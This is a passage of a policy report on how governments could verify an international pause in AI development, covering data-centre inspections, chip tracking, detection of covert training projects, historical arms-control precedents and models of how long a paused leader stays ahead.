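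*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains in detail how outsiders could check the use of thousands of AI chips over several months. Inspectors would have to confirm that the owner's declarations are accurate, that the declared work is permitted, that the declared clusters ran no other large job, and that no large cluster is missing from the declarations. A cheater will pick whichever violation is hardest to detect, so if inspectors would catch 90 percent of false declarations but only 30 percent of hidden clusters, the real detection rate is 30 percent.

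The paper describes six layers of checks, three based on equipment and three on people. Each could in principle cover all four tasks.

Security features inside the chips would give the most direct view of what they are running. With "secure boot", a chip runs only approved system software, and that software could make the chip sign a certificate for every job, recording the model, code and data. The certificates would miss any work on a chip whose protections someone had broken. Versions of these features are already common, but Baker and colleagues doubt that they would withstand a determined state. They cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions. Manufacturers can't usually repair such flaws in finished hardware, and replacing four million AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

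Network taps would record data passing between chips or servers. In a large training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange updates, so inspectors could learn a lot from this traffic. But a tap on a link carrying 100 gigabytes a second would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so taps would have to keep random samples or process the data immediately. Taps between servers would miss exchanges inside each server, and inspectors could not use encrypted traffic without the key. As of 2025, nobody had found a way to prove from the traffic that a cluster ran only its declared job.

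A newer proposal, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), would have inspectors record a timestamped hash of everything that enters or leaves the data centre, instead of storing the traffic. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. The owner keeps the data and must show, on request, that the declared work matches the hashes. This would stop an owner from inventing a different history afterwards. Inspectors would still have to judge whether the declared work was allowed.

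Another layer of monitoring uses sensors that measure power use, temperature or electromagnetic signals. Inspectors would calculate what the declared work should have required and compare it with the readings. A cluster doing undeclared work would use more power than expected, or its declared jobs would seem unusually slow. This method would miss any work smaller than its margin of error. An error of 5 percent on 100,000 chips could hide the work of 5,000, which would need almost a year to finish the 17-day training run. The sensors could be simple, but precise checks might require one per chip, or millions in all. Researchers have also not yet worked out how to predict the readings accurately enough.

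Whistleblower programmes rely on violations being harder to keep secret when more people know about them. Employees could privately read what their company had declared and regularly meet inspectors in person. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. If that many people knew of a violation and each had an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 94 percent, compared with 18 percent if only 20 people knew. Governments and companies already run such programmes in other fields and could set them up quickly for AI. But an engineer who reported a Chinese or American state project to foreign inspectors would take an enormous personal risk.

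Interviews could catch people who did not intend to report anything, because their accounts might conflict. Interviews are also ready to use, and an agreement could limit the questions to protect unrelated secrets. A small group with a rehearsed story might still avoid detection. Baker and colleagues say better lie detectors would help, but they do not recommend developing them because governments could abuse them.

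Finally, national intelligence agencies already intercept messages, break into computers and recruit informants without the other country's consent. Nobody can say how reliably they would detect a violation, and other countries would find it hard to check their claims. Even so, the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from national agencies.

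Several mediocre layers of monitoring can work well together. If each has an independent 40 percent chance of detecting a violation, three layers together have a 78 percent chance, four have 87 percent and five have 92 percent. The earlier game required seven in eight (87.5 percent) when undetected cheating had a payoff of 10, so four layers would fall just short. In practice the layers would not be fully independent. For example, a government that entrusted a secret run to 20 loyal engineers would weaken both the whistleblower programme and the interviews. AI makes it easier to keep the team that small, because developers need fewer people when models do more of their research.

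### One cluster, from chip count to proof

Suppose the owner of the 100,000-chip cluster declares that it is serving existing models to customers during a pause. A check on that claim could combine several of these methods. The figures below are invented.

Inspectors would begin by checking the building against its plans for hidden rooms and checking the chips against a list of serial numbers. A random sample of the chips would be enough. If 2,000 were missing and the inspectors looked for 200 picked at random from the list, they would have a 98 percent chance of discovering that at least one was gone. They would then use cameras with tamper-evident seals to detect chips leaving the building. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, write that governments could start such inspections immediately. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI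 Compute* (2026) also rates them "currently deployable", but notes that they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

Next, the owner would account for the chips' time. Over 30 days, 100,000 chips have 72 million chip-hours.

| Declared use | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Serving customers | 60 million |
| Permitted research | 4 million |
| Idle or under repair | 6 million |
| Unexplained | 2 million |

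The 17-day training run would take about 42 million chip-hours, so one cluster's unexplained time would add up to such a run only after 21 months. Ten clusters with the same gap would reach that total in about two months, so inspectors have to add up the gaps across a whole country. They also have to tighten the limit as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third in a year, a single cluster's gap would be enough for an equally capable run after seven months instead of 21.

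Power meters could test whether the chips declared idle were in fact idle. They would help less with the 60 million chip-hours declared as serving customers, which is where a clever cheater would hide training. The owner might answer customers with a small model while claiming to use a large one, and train on the chips this freed.

To catch false declarations, inspectors would rerun random pieces of the declared work on separate computers. The declared model, given the same prompt, should produce nearly the same answer. If 5 percent of the pieces were false, 60 samples would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. If only 1 percent were false, inspectors would need about 300 samples. Exact matches are hard to get because large models do not always produce identical results. A cheater may also be able to forge records that pass. Baker and colleagues propose further tests for forgeries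 but do not know which would be sufficient.

Inspectors would then have to establish that the work was permitted. A pause would simplify this, because most of the permitted models would already exist. Inspectors could hash each model's parameters on the first day and check later that the cluster was still running the same ones. An update to fix a security problem would change the hash and need separate approval.

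The hardest step is to rule out hidden training while a data centre serves customers. A cheater could pass training data between groups of chips by hiding it in ordinary-looking answers. The forum post *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* sets demanding conditions for being confident that checks would slow training substantially. Inspectors could meet them, for example, by accounting for more than 95 percent of the computation, or by wiping the chips' memory every few minutes so that training progress could not build up there. According to the post, no known prototype met any of its thresholds.

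A cruder method, described by Scher and Thiergart, would connect chips quickly within groups of perhaps 128 but very slowly to anything outside the group. Chatbot answers are short, so a link carrying one megabyte a second could deliver roughly 200,000 words a second. A full set of training updates for a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, would take 23 days to cross the same link. Inspectors would not have to see any code. But if developers learned to compress the updates a thousandfold, the time would fall to 33 minutes. Advances in training across scattered sites could therefore make this method less effective, and could also force inspectors to monitor data centres with only about 5,000 chips.

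If the figures still did not add up, Baker and colleagues would have inspectors ask for an explanation and investigate further if they did not get a good one. The inspectors could then demand closer checks or a temporary shutdown of the cluster. The paper also suggests a way to judge whether a company cheated without its government's involvement. A government that can monitor its own data centres should notice a violation before foreigners do. If it reports the company promptly, it was probably not involved, but if it says nothing, the other side has reason to suspect that it was.

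### Whom each side would let in

If the United States and China inspected each other's data centres, each country's inspectors could draw on its own intelligence, but the host would suspect them of spying. An international agency would raise less suspicion, but it would take longer to set up and would not have a major power's intelligence to draw on. As a compromise, Baker and colleagues suggest that a national inspection office hire citizens of third countries to conduct interviews.

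Chinese and Western researchers have begun to look for methods that both governments could accept. In their paper of 24 November 2026, Shih and colleagues discuss how to turn broad goals for AI into specific claims that someone can check. For example, "neither country is building dangerous AI" is too vague to inspect, but "this cluster ran only these models in March" is specific enough. They describe oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based checks as complementary, and consider how the two countries could develop the technology so that both trust it. This matters because each side would suspect a device designed solely by the other.

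The paper does not bind either government, and Shih and colleagues write that finding arrangements acceptable to both will require talks with public authorities and companies. The AI dialogue that Washington and Beijing agreed to hold would be one place to start, and IFP recommends using it to prepare verification measures.

### What inspections could give away

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare partly because inspections thorough enough to reveal cheating can also expose weaknesses that the other side could exploit. This risk is the most serious objection to inspecting data centres. Copying a model's parameters gives a rival the model itself, whereas a rival who learns how a missile works still has to build one. Inspectors could also learn about training methods, customers' data or gaps in the site's defences. Monitoring devices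 could contain hidden tools for espionage or sabotage.

Secrecy can therefore prevent a deal. In the earlier game, mutual restraint was worth only 1 more than the race, so a government would accept inspections only if the harm from exposing its secrets was less than 1. Inspections that catch half of all cheating may meet this condition. But if a secret advance is worth 10, inspections must catch seven in eight cases of cheating, and the secrets they expose may do more harm than the deal does good. The governments most afraid of a secret advance would then need the most intrusive inspections, which they would be least willing to allow.

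Some protections have long been used in nuclear arms control, where officials from the host country accompany inspectors throughout their visits. The United States and the Soviet Union also told each other where their nuclear bases were, despite the risk of making them easier to attack, so disclosing the location of a data centre should be possible too. Baker and colleagues consider a data centre's location much less sensitive than the details of what its chips are doing.

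For those details, they propose a small "trusted cluster" on which inspectors could rerun declared work. The inspectors would supply, guard and operate the computers. The host would control the surrounding room, block radio signals and check that nobody left with a storage device. The host's models could be loaded onto the cluster, but only a short result could leave it. A thousand pass-or-fail answers contain only a thousand bits, far too few to reconstruct a trillion-parameter model, which contains 16 trillion bits when stored at 16 bits per parameter. In 2025, the paper still listed building such clusters as an unsolved problem.

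Confidential Computing might achieve something similar inside ordinary AI chips. Both sides approve a program in advance, encrypt their data so that only this program can use it, and receive a signed result. Companies including Nvidia and Huawei have built or announced versions. The UK AI Security Institute has used the technology in a trial of confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, an organisation that develops privacy tools. Confidential Computing is therefore more mature than the trusted cluster, but it relies on the same kinds of chip security that researchers keep breaking. The trial also involved a willing company, so it did not test how well the technology would hold up against a state trying to cheat.

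Cryptographic proofs would depend less on trusting the other side's hardware. As Lawfare explains, one party can run agreed code on private data and prove the result is correct without revealing the data. The idea has support in China too. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong argues that modern cryptography can already prove that something happened without revealing anything about a model's parameters or data. But proving that a cluster did one permitted job would not show that it did nothing else, so inspectors would still need the chip count and the account of chip-hours.

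The Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* concluded in July 2025 that governments could probably verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Scher and Thiergart were also hopeful. They found that most methods needed years of research first, but pointed out that physical access can often replace missing technology. A pause that begins soon would have to do without most of the methods that best protect secrets, because they are not ready.

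Governments that need to act quickly could start with measures that reveal little, such as counting chips, installing cameras and power meters, and slowing the connections between groups of chips. They would have to accept wider margins of error, and probably less efficient service for customers. China would also have to disclose how many advanced chips it has, which it may consider one of its most important secrets.

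## Finding a secret project

Inspectors at a declared data centre can account only for the chips the owner shows them. A government planning a secret advance would probably use chips it had never declared. Its chances of success would depend on how many chips it could hide and how soon the other side found them.

### How many chips could be missing

Smugglers have brought many advanced AI chips into China, even though the United States has restricted their sale there since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled in by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. The central estimate is about a third of China's AI compute and 3 percent of the world's.

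Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, estimated the total in two ways. The first method added up the chips mentioned in indictments and press investigations, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. The second multiplied the number of dealers in China's grey market by the quantities they seemed to sell. The two methods gave medians of 530,000 and 700,000, which agree fairly well. But the first depends on a guess that investigators notice about a quarter of all smuggling, and Epoch AI thinks the true share could be anywhere from 10 to 80 percent.

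Trade statistics also suggest large-scale smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia for 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

Chips smuggled into China are hidden from the US government, but not necessarily from the Chinese government. Selling them is legal inside China, so many may sit in ordinary data centres that the Chinese government could declare if it joined a pause. If the two governments cooperated, they might therefore lose track of far fewer chips than the US has lost track of through smuggling.

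Chips are missing from the public record in other countries too. Epoch AI counts 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, and researchers have traced 15.7 million of them to a particular company. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) expect that investigators could trace all but about a million of the other 4.5 million. They treat that remainder as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

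### Plan A's figure of 99 percent

Plan A assumes that very little would stay hidden. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising the 80,000 Hours interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, write that about 99 percent of AI-relevant compute sits in "large, declarable data centres". Astral Codex Ten says the United States and China could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips. A reader's comment on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the estimate behind these numbers. If China competently diverted chips starting a year before the deal, it could probably get between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. That range is an 80 percent interval and assumes that the United States also carries out its side of the plan competently.

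Public evidence does not confirm the 99 percent figure. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the sites in Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres hold only 15 percent of the world's frontier chips. The real share in large data centres must be higher, because the catalogue includes only the biggest and most visible sites. The 15.7 million chips with known owners are 78 percent of the total. If investigators traced all but a million chips, they would have accounted for 95 percent. Governments could do better than outside researchers because they can demand sales records and send inspectors, but until they do, 95 percent is a safer assumption than 99.

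The United States would also depend on Chinese records for part of the count. Epoch AI expects the Chinese company Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. That is small in a race, but it could be several times the 1 percent that Plan A allows for, and American officials cannot check Huawei's customer lists as they can Nvidia's. An owner can also fail to report a "declarable" data centre.

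Even 1 percent of 20.2 million chips is about 200,000, twice as many as in the cluster that finished a large training run in 17 days in the earlier example. The 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents were comparable to everything that xAI, a leading American developer, had at the end of 2025. If the hidden share stays the same, the number of hidden chips grows with the world's stock. The discussion of Plan A gives a median of 1.5 million H100-equivalents for a secret project at the start of the deal, before allowing for the chance of detection.

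### What gives a hidden site away

The best place to look for missing chips is the supply chain. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres, partly because few companies make the chips and because several small sites can increasingly work together as one. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the advanced processors, three companies make the high-speed memory they need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. If governments followed every new chip from the factory to a monitored site, a secret project could not grow, and investigators would only need to look for chips made before the deal.

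Heat could reveal those older chips. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, which the building has to get rid of. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place on a building that covers only about 2,000 square metres. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which software examining satellite images of known data centres recognised every one above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that.

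The cooling equipment at a site with 1,000 chips looks much like that of a hospital or hotel. A site with 100 chips fits into a shipping container. The 10-megawatt limit comes from a single open study with a small sample, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

Electricity records could narrow the search, because a data centre draws nearly the same power day and night while most offices and shops do not. Cryptocurrency mines and some factories have steady loads too, however. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, which is few enough for inspectors to visit. Above 0.1 megawatts, the estimate rises to between 10,000 and 30,000, and millions of ordinary businesses use about as much power as the smallest of these. Satellite images can be taken without a government's permission, but electricity records come from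 utilities, and a government hiding a data centre could withhold or alter them.

Building permits, company documents and equipment orders can also reveal a site, though smaller sites leave fewer of these records. All of these limits assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think that outsiders cannot rule out a government hiding a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although one at the upper end of that range would be difficult to hide.

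Spreading a large secret project over many small sites gives investigators more chances to find it. Suppose 200,000 hidden chips are split among 20 sites of 10,000, and investigators have an independent 10 percent chance of finding each site in a year. They then have an 88 percent chance of finding at least one. If the chips are instead split among 200 sites of 1,000, and the chance of finding each site falls to 1 percent, the chance of finding at least one is still 87 percent. After finding one site, investigators would also know to look for the rest.

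In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) judges whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work the most effective ways to detect covert projects. He suggests paying informants, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. The Commission gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Governments could also offer asylum to a whistleblower's whole family, which would matter to engineers whose relatives live under the government they are reporting.

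A tip is useful only if inspectors can follow it up. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which may not refuse. No member has ever demanded one. The parties to an AI pause could adopt the same rule, but a government might not risk a diplomatic quarrel over an uncertain tip.

### How long a small project would need

A hidden project with few chips would be slow at first. Suppose the leader's last training run before the pause took three months, and a secret project has 1 percent of the leader's compute. With the same methods, the project would need 300 months, or 25 years, to repeat the run.

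Better methods shorten the run. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, as Scher and colleagues assumed, a run that started one year into the pause would take 100 months, one that started after two years would take 33, and one that started after three years would take about 11. The last would finish 47 months into the pause, sooner than a run that started much earlier or much later.

More recent estimates of the rate of progress are higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, counting all stages of training, with an 80 percent interval from twofold to fiftyfold. The table applies these rates to the same project.

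| Yearly fall in compute needed | Length of run begun after one year | Length of run begun after two years | Earliest finish after the pause begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 150 months | 75 months | 67 months |
| Threefold | 100 months | 33 months | 47 months |
| Tenfold | 30 months | 3 months | 26 months |
| Fiftyfold | 6 months | 4 days | 17 months |

At Epoch AI's best guess, the secret project matches the paused leader in a little over two years instead of almost four.

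Other researchers' estimates vary as widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study's estimate of a two- to sixfold improvement a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) has a central estimate of sixfold and a range from no improvement to fiftyfold. The highest estimate is in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which measures how quickly the compute needed to reach a level of capability falls after a model first reaches it. This is the relevant rate for a secret project trying to match a paused leader. But the method fits a line through the most efficient models at each level, and Epoch AI warns that such lines often depend on only a few models and have sometimes produced absurd rates, such as 30,000-fold a year.

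People sometimes confuse these training figures with the falling price of using finished models. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given benchmark score falls five- to tenfold a year. Part of that comes from cheaper hardware and competition between sellers, and without those effects the improvement was about threefold. A company can cut its prices without making it any easier for a secret project to train a model.

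Progress during a pause could be much slower than the rates in the table suggest, because they all come from years when companies were spending heavily on research and using ever more compute. Scher guesses that if governments made frontier research a crime, the effort going into it would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, though he calls this speculative.

Small projects may also benefit less from new methods than large ones do. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared modern language models with an older design and found that the savings in computation grow with the size of the run. According to Epoch AI, the modern design needed 6.3 times less computation in very small runs and 26 times less in runs thirty times as large. The study also found that most of the gains came from two changes, the move to the transformer and a better balance between model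 size and data. A secret project might wait years for the next change of that kind.

Other factors would help the cheater. Epoch AI suspects that much of the measured progress comes from better training data, and a secret project could generate such data using models still on sale during the pause. In one early case of distillation, a small language model kept 97 percent of a larger one's performance with 3 percent of the training compute. The project might also have more than 1 percent of the leader's compute. If it had 10 percent and methods improved tenfold a year, it could finish in 14 months.

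If the cheater is the leader, it already has the best model and has to build a better one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. At the tenfold rate, a run five times the size of the leader's last one would take the 1 percent project about eight months longer, or nearly three years in total.

Plan A treats this danger as less serious. Astral Codex Ten reports the Plan A team's calculation that a project with 1.5 percent of the compute would need more than a decade to start an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, and gain a decisive advantage. That goal is much more distant than matching a paused model. Plan A's open projects would also keep advancing, whereas a complete halt would give a secret project a fixed target. *Additional research for Plan A* says that team members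 had different intuitions about covert projects and that the team remains substantially uncertain.

### Why research is harder to watch than chips

Research is harder to detect than chips, which somebody has to buy, power and cool. An idea leaves almost no trace until someone tests it, and the test may be small. Scher cites a finding that developers needed fewer than eight H100 chips for around half of the innovations used in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

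Researchers become more visible when they test whether an idea works at scale. Many methods work in small experiments but fail in large models, so a secret laboratory would eventually need a bigger cluster to find out which of its ideas were any good.

Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance with limits on research, whatever research the agreement prohibits. At known AI companies, an AI system could read all the code and experiment logs and report only apparent violations, which would protect trade secrets. Inspectors would still have to make sure the company had submitted all its code and nobody had tricked the reviewing system. Full-time auditors could work inside the companies, as American nuclear regulators have done at power plants since 1978. Researchers could also register their plans in advance and submit papers for review before publication, although it is hard to predict where a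 line of research will lead.

One of his more useful ideas is to examine the training code on declared clusters for unpublished methods. A secret laboratory might discover a better algorithm on a few hidden chips and then want to use it on a large, monitored cluster. Inspectors who saw the unfamiliar method would have a reason to ask where it came from. This would keep the discovery off most of the world's compute, though the laboratory could still use it on its hidden chips.

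Inspectors could also check what existing models are doing for their users, since a model that writes code for customers can also write code for AI experiments. But users can disguise forbidden work as something harmless. Governments could instead let chips run only approved models. But Scher notes that the closest precedent, the software locks on films and music, has a poor record, and nobody can yet establish an upper limit on what a model can do.

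AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* is much more optimistic. It argues that human auditors could easily spot prohibited research because most AI companies already record their employees' screens and keystrokes and save experiment logs. This is a good argument for known companies such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, but it does not help auditors find a laboratory they have never heard of. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest part of the problem.

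Secret projects become harder to find as AI systems take over more research, because a project then needs mainly chips, and investigators can no longer rely on watching the few human experts. Scher sees one advantage for inspectors, since close surveillance of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than surveillance of people. He warns that governments could misuse some of the other methods for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

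### How long earlier programmes stayed hidden

Governments have kept large weapons programmes secret for years, even after promising not to have them.

| Programme | When the secret work began | What exposed it | Time hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | Continued after Moscow signed the ban in 1972 | A scientist who defected in 1989 | About 17 years |
| Iraqi uranium enrichment | Early 1980s | Inspections after the 1991 Gulf War, helped by a defector | About 10 years |
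| Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz | Construction began around 2000 | An exiled opposition group in August 2002 | About 2 years |

The Soviet case shows how long a suspicion can go unproven. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The United States suspected a violation, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and the treaty had no inspectors who could settle the matter. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only when the scientist Vladimir Pasechnik defected ten years later.

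Inspectors regularly visited Iraq's nuclear centre at Tuwaitha to check the material Iraq had declared, while Iraqi scientists worked on enrichment in other buildings there. Iranian exiles exposed the enrichment plant at Natanz when it was a large construction site and had not yet enriched any uranium. But Iran had been working on centrifuges since the mid-1980s, so the programme behind the plant stayed out of public view for about 17 years. Foreign intelligence agencies may have known about it sooner.

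These are famous cases that outsiders eventually uncovered, so they cannot be used to estimate an average. They exclude programmes that nobody has found and those that governments stopped within months. Still, defectors or exiles played a part in all three discoveries, which supports Scher's emphasis on informants.

An AI pause would need faster detection than this. In the earlier game, when undetected cheating had a payoff of 10, the other side had to detect it seven times in eight. To reach that rate, investigators would need a 61 percent chance of finding a secret project each year if the project takes 26 months, or a 41 percent chance if it takes 47 months. Even at 41 percent a year, a programme would have only about one chance in 200 of staying hidden for ten years, as Iraq's did. Investigators looking for AI chips would have better satellite coverage and, for most chips, a manufacturer's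 sales records, but they would have much less time.

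## Demilitarized zones and the time to respond

Finding a secret AI project helps only if the other side still has time to respond. After a war, armies can gain that time by moving apart, because forces launching a surprise attack must then cross open ground while the defenders prepare.

### What separation did for ceasefires

According to Charap and colleagues, Fortna and Mattes both found that demilitarized zones often accompany stable peace. In Fortna's cases, peace almost always lasted where at least 2 km separated the two armies, as after the 1969 war between El Salvador and Honduras. Peace broke down in every case with a limited or partial zone. After their 1965 war, Indian and Pakistani troops stood less than 30 yards apart in some places, and the two countries fought again.

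A buffer zone does not separate the two sides if one of them occupies it. Under the January 2025 deal between Israel and Hamas, Israeli forces were to withdraw to "buffer zones" within 700 metres of Gaza's border. Good Authority points out that Israeli troops would still hold those zones, so the two sides would remain in contact. Separation makes accidents less likely, because soldiers who don't meet have fewer chances to shoot each other by mistake.

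Withdrawals beyond the prewar line were also associated with lasting peace. Peace was unstable where one side kept territory it had taken, as Israel did after 1967. Governments' intentions may again explain part of this, since a government planning to attack has good reason to refuse a wide demilitarized zone.

A demilitarized zone also delays an attack, whatever either government intends. The length of the delay matters more than the width of the zone. An armoured column driving at 20 km an hour crosses 2 km in six minutes. Charap and colleagues warn that a zone in Ukraine might have to be much wider than 2 km, because armies now have drones and better long-range weapons.

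### The Sinai buffer

Egypt and Israel combined distance with sensors in the Sinai. United Nations observers had monitored their armistice after the 1956 war, but they left in 1967 at Egypt's request, and another war began within weeks. After the two countries fought again in October 1973, an agreement in January 1974 put a narrow UN zone between their armies.

A second agreement, in September 1975, moved the two armies much further apart. The agreement, printed in the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General*, made the land between two mapped lines a buffer zone under a UN force and barred all military forces from a second area to the south. *Genesis of the U.S. Sinai Support Mission*, a US government history, gives the width of the main buffer as 10 miles (16 km) at its narrowest and about 35 miles (56 km) at its widest. Each army could keep only limited forces in a strip on its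 side of the buffer, so a large attack would have had to start from further back.

Israel gave up two mountain passes that armies had traditionally used as invasion routes, but it insisted on keeping an electronic surveillance station at one end of one of them. Egypt got the right to build a station at the other end. Each country used its station to watch for military preparations deep in the other's territory, and American officers checked that neither used its station for anything else.

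The Americans also watched the passes. They buried sensors that picked up the vibrations of a vehicle about 500 metres away or a person about 50 metres away. Two people at each of three watch stations identified whatever had set off the sensors. A report could reach Egypt, Israel and the United Nations within five minutes. The table shows how much warning such an alert would give in zones of different widths if a column moved at 20 km an hour and set off a sensor as it entered the zone.

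| Width of the zone | Time to cross it | Time left after a five-minute alert |
|---|---|---|
| 2 km | 6 minutes | 1 minute |
| 16 km | 48 minutes | 43 minutes |
| 56 km | 2 hours 48 minutes | 2 hours 43 minutes |

About 6,000 vehicles a month passed through the sensor fields, nearly all of them authorised. In almost four years the mission reported 90 violations, or about one for every 3,000 vehicles, and the US history describes all of them as minor. It attributes 67 to Israel and two to Egypt. But the monitored area touched the Israeli line and stopped about 8 km short of the Egyptian one, so small Israeli intrusions were much easier to detect. Inspectors in an AI pause could get similarly lopsided figures if they watched one country's data centres more closely than the other's.

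In Torgerson's December 1976 press report, *Camels not deterred by surveillance*, the mission's supervisors say the system effectively prevents wars like those of 1967 and 1973. They had been running it for nine months, and nobody had tried to attack. The US history gives most of the credit to both governments' determination to honour the agreement. Egypt had reopened the Suez Canal before signing, the United States had given Israel a separate assurance, and Egypt and Israel made peace in 1979. The Sinai is therefore better evidence that distance and sensors can provide warning than that the warning prevented a war.

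### Stopping well below the dangerous level

The AI counterpart to a demilitarized zone, inferred from these cases, is to stop development well below the level of capability that governments consider dangerous. A country that cheats then has further to go before it can do serious harm. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran similarly limited uranium and centrifuges, and aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough material for one bomb.

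An AI margin can be smaller than it looks, because better models speed up the research that leads to their successors. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes a scenario in which this happens. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, uses a capability scale that runs from 0, an AI system that automates machine learning engineering, to 1, a system that surpasses human scientists in every field. In this scenario, a leading laboratory working at full speed needs 18 months to get from 0 to 1. The table applies his formula to pauses at different levels.

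| Level at which development stops | Full-speed work left to reach 1 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 18 months |
| 0.25 | 7 months |
| 0.5 | 3 months |
| 0.75 | 1 month |

A pause at the halfway point leaves half of the distance but only a sixth of the time. A secret project with fewer chips would take longer than the times in the table, but it would still cover each stretch faster than the one before.

Better algorithms shrink the margin too. Suppose an agreement limits training runs to a tenth of the compute that experts think a dangerous model would need. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, the margin disappears in about two years and one month. If it falls tenfold a year, the rate Epoch AI considers most likely, the margin disappears in one year. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit, much as armies now need wider demilitarized zones.

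A pause that leaves existing models in use cannot set its limit below the level of those models. If they are already too close to the danger, a government could create a safety margin only by withdrawing some of them. This would show good faith because it requires a sacrifice, like withdrawing troops beyond the prewar line. But it would be harder to verify than the removal of tanks, because outsiders cannot see whether a company kept a copy of a model it says it deleted. The leader would also give up more than the follower, whose best models might already be below the limit.

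Negotiators can also give each side more time to respond by making it slow to switch inference chips to training. If inspectors notice a large run a week after it starts on the 100,000 chips that can finish it in 17 days, the other side has 10 days left to respond. If the agreement allows only slow connections between groups of chips, the owner might first need 60 days to install fast ones. Inspectors who notice the rewiring after a week would then leave the other side 70 days, because 53 days of rewiring and the whole 17-day run would still remain.

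An exemption could undo this protection, as gaps did in partial demilitarized zones. If the owner may keep fast connections on 25,000 of the chips for permitted research, those chips can complete the whole training run in 68 days. Rewiring all 100,000 chips and training on them would take 77 days. The exempt chips would also need no construction work that could alert inspectors.

### How long a paused leader stays ahead

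Gan mainly examines how long the other side has to respond and whether that time is enough to make a pause hold. He starts with the case of a leader that stops while a follower continues.

Each month, the follower's own research narrows the gap by a fixed amount, *a*, and learning from the leader narrows it by a fixed share, *d*, of whatever gap remains. A gap of *G* therefore shrinks by *a* + *dG* a month. The learning slows as the gap closes, because the follower has less left to copy, while its own research continues at the same speed.

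When the leader stops, the speed of learning divided by the speed of the follower's own research is *u* = *dG*/*a*, where *G* is the gap at that time. The follower catches up after ln(1 + *u*)/*d* months, where ln is the natural logarithm.

For example, suppose the follower is six months behind and has been keeping pace with the leader. Learning closes 13.2 percent of the gap each month and starts out 3.9 times as fast as the follower's own research. The follower catches up in ln(4.9)/0.132, or 12 months, so the six-month lead gives the leader a year to respond. The follower slows as the gap narrows, to 60 percent of its original speed when half the gap is closed and 20 percent at the end.

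This would give the leader more time than Amodei suggests when he argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. But Gan assumed the 12 months, based on the AI Futures Project's judgement, and worked backwards to find how much of the follower's progress must come from learning from the leader. The share is 80 percent with a six-month lead, 94 percent with a four-month lead and 58 percent with an eight-month lead. Nobody has measured the real share for China. If Chinese companies rely mostly on their own research, a six-month lead gives the leader little more than six months.

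The formula assumes that the follower's own research runs at a constant speed. In Gan's full model, which he uses for his later results, research speeds up as models improve and as each country installs more chips. He sets it up so that the follower again starts six months behind and needs 12 months to catch up. In this version, learning closes 10.6 percent of the gap each month and supplies 81 percent of the follower's initial progress.

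A leader could also slow down without stopping. In the full model, it stays ahead indefinitely if it spends 0.86 percent of its compute on capability research, compared with 50 percent at full speed. But the follower would come so close that the leader would have almost no time to respond to a sudden advance. A government that checked only whether it was still ahead would miss this danger.

### Why the time runs down during a pause

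If both countries stop, the gap in capability stays the same. But Gan assumes that both keep adding chips, with compute doubling every six months. If they resumed research after a year, they would have four times the compute, which would double the speed of research in his model.

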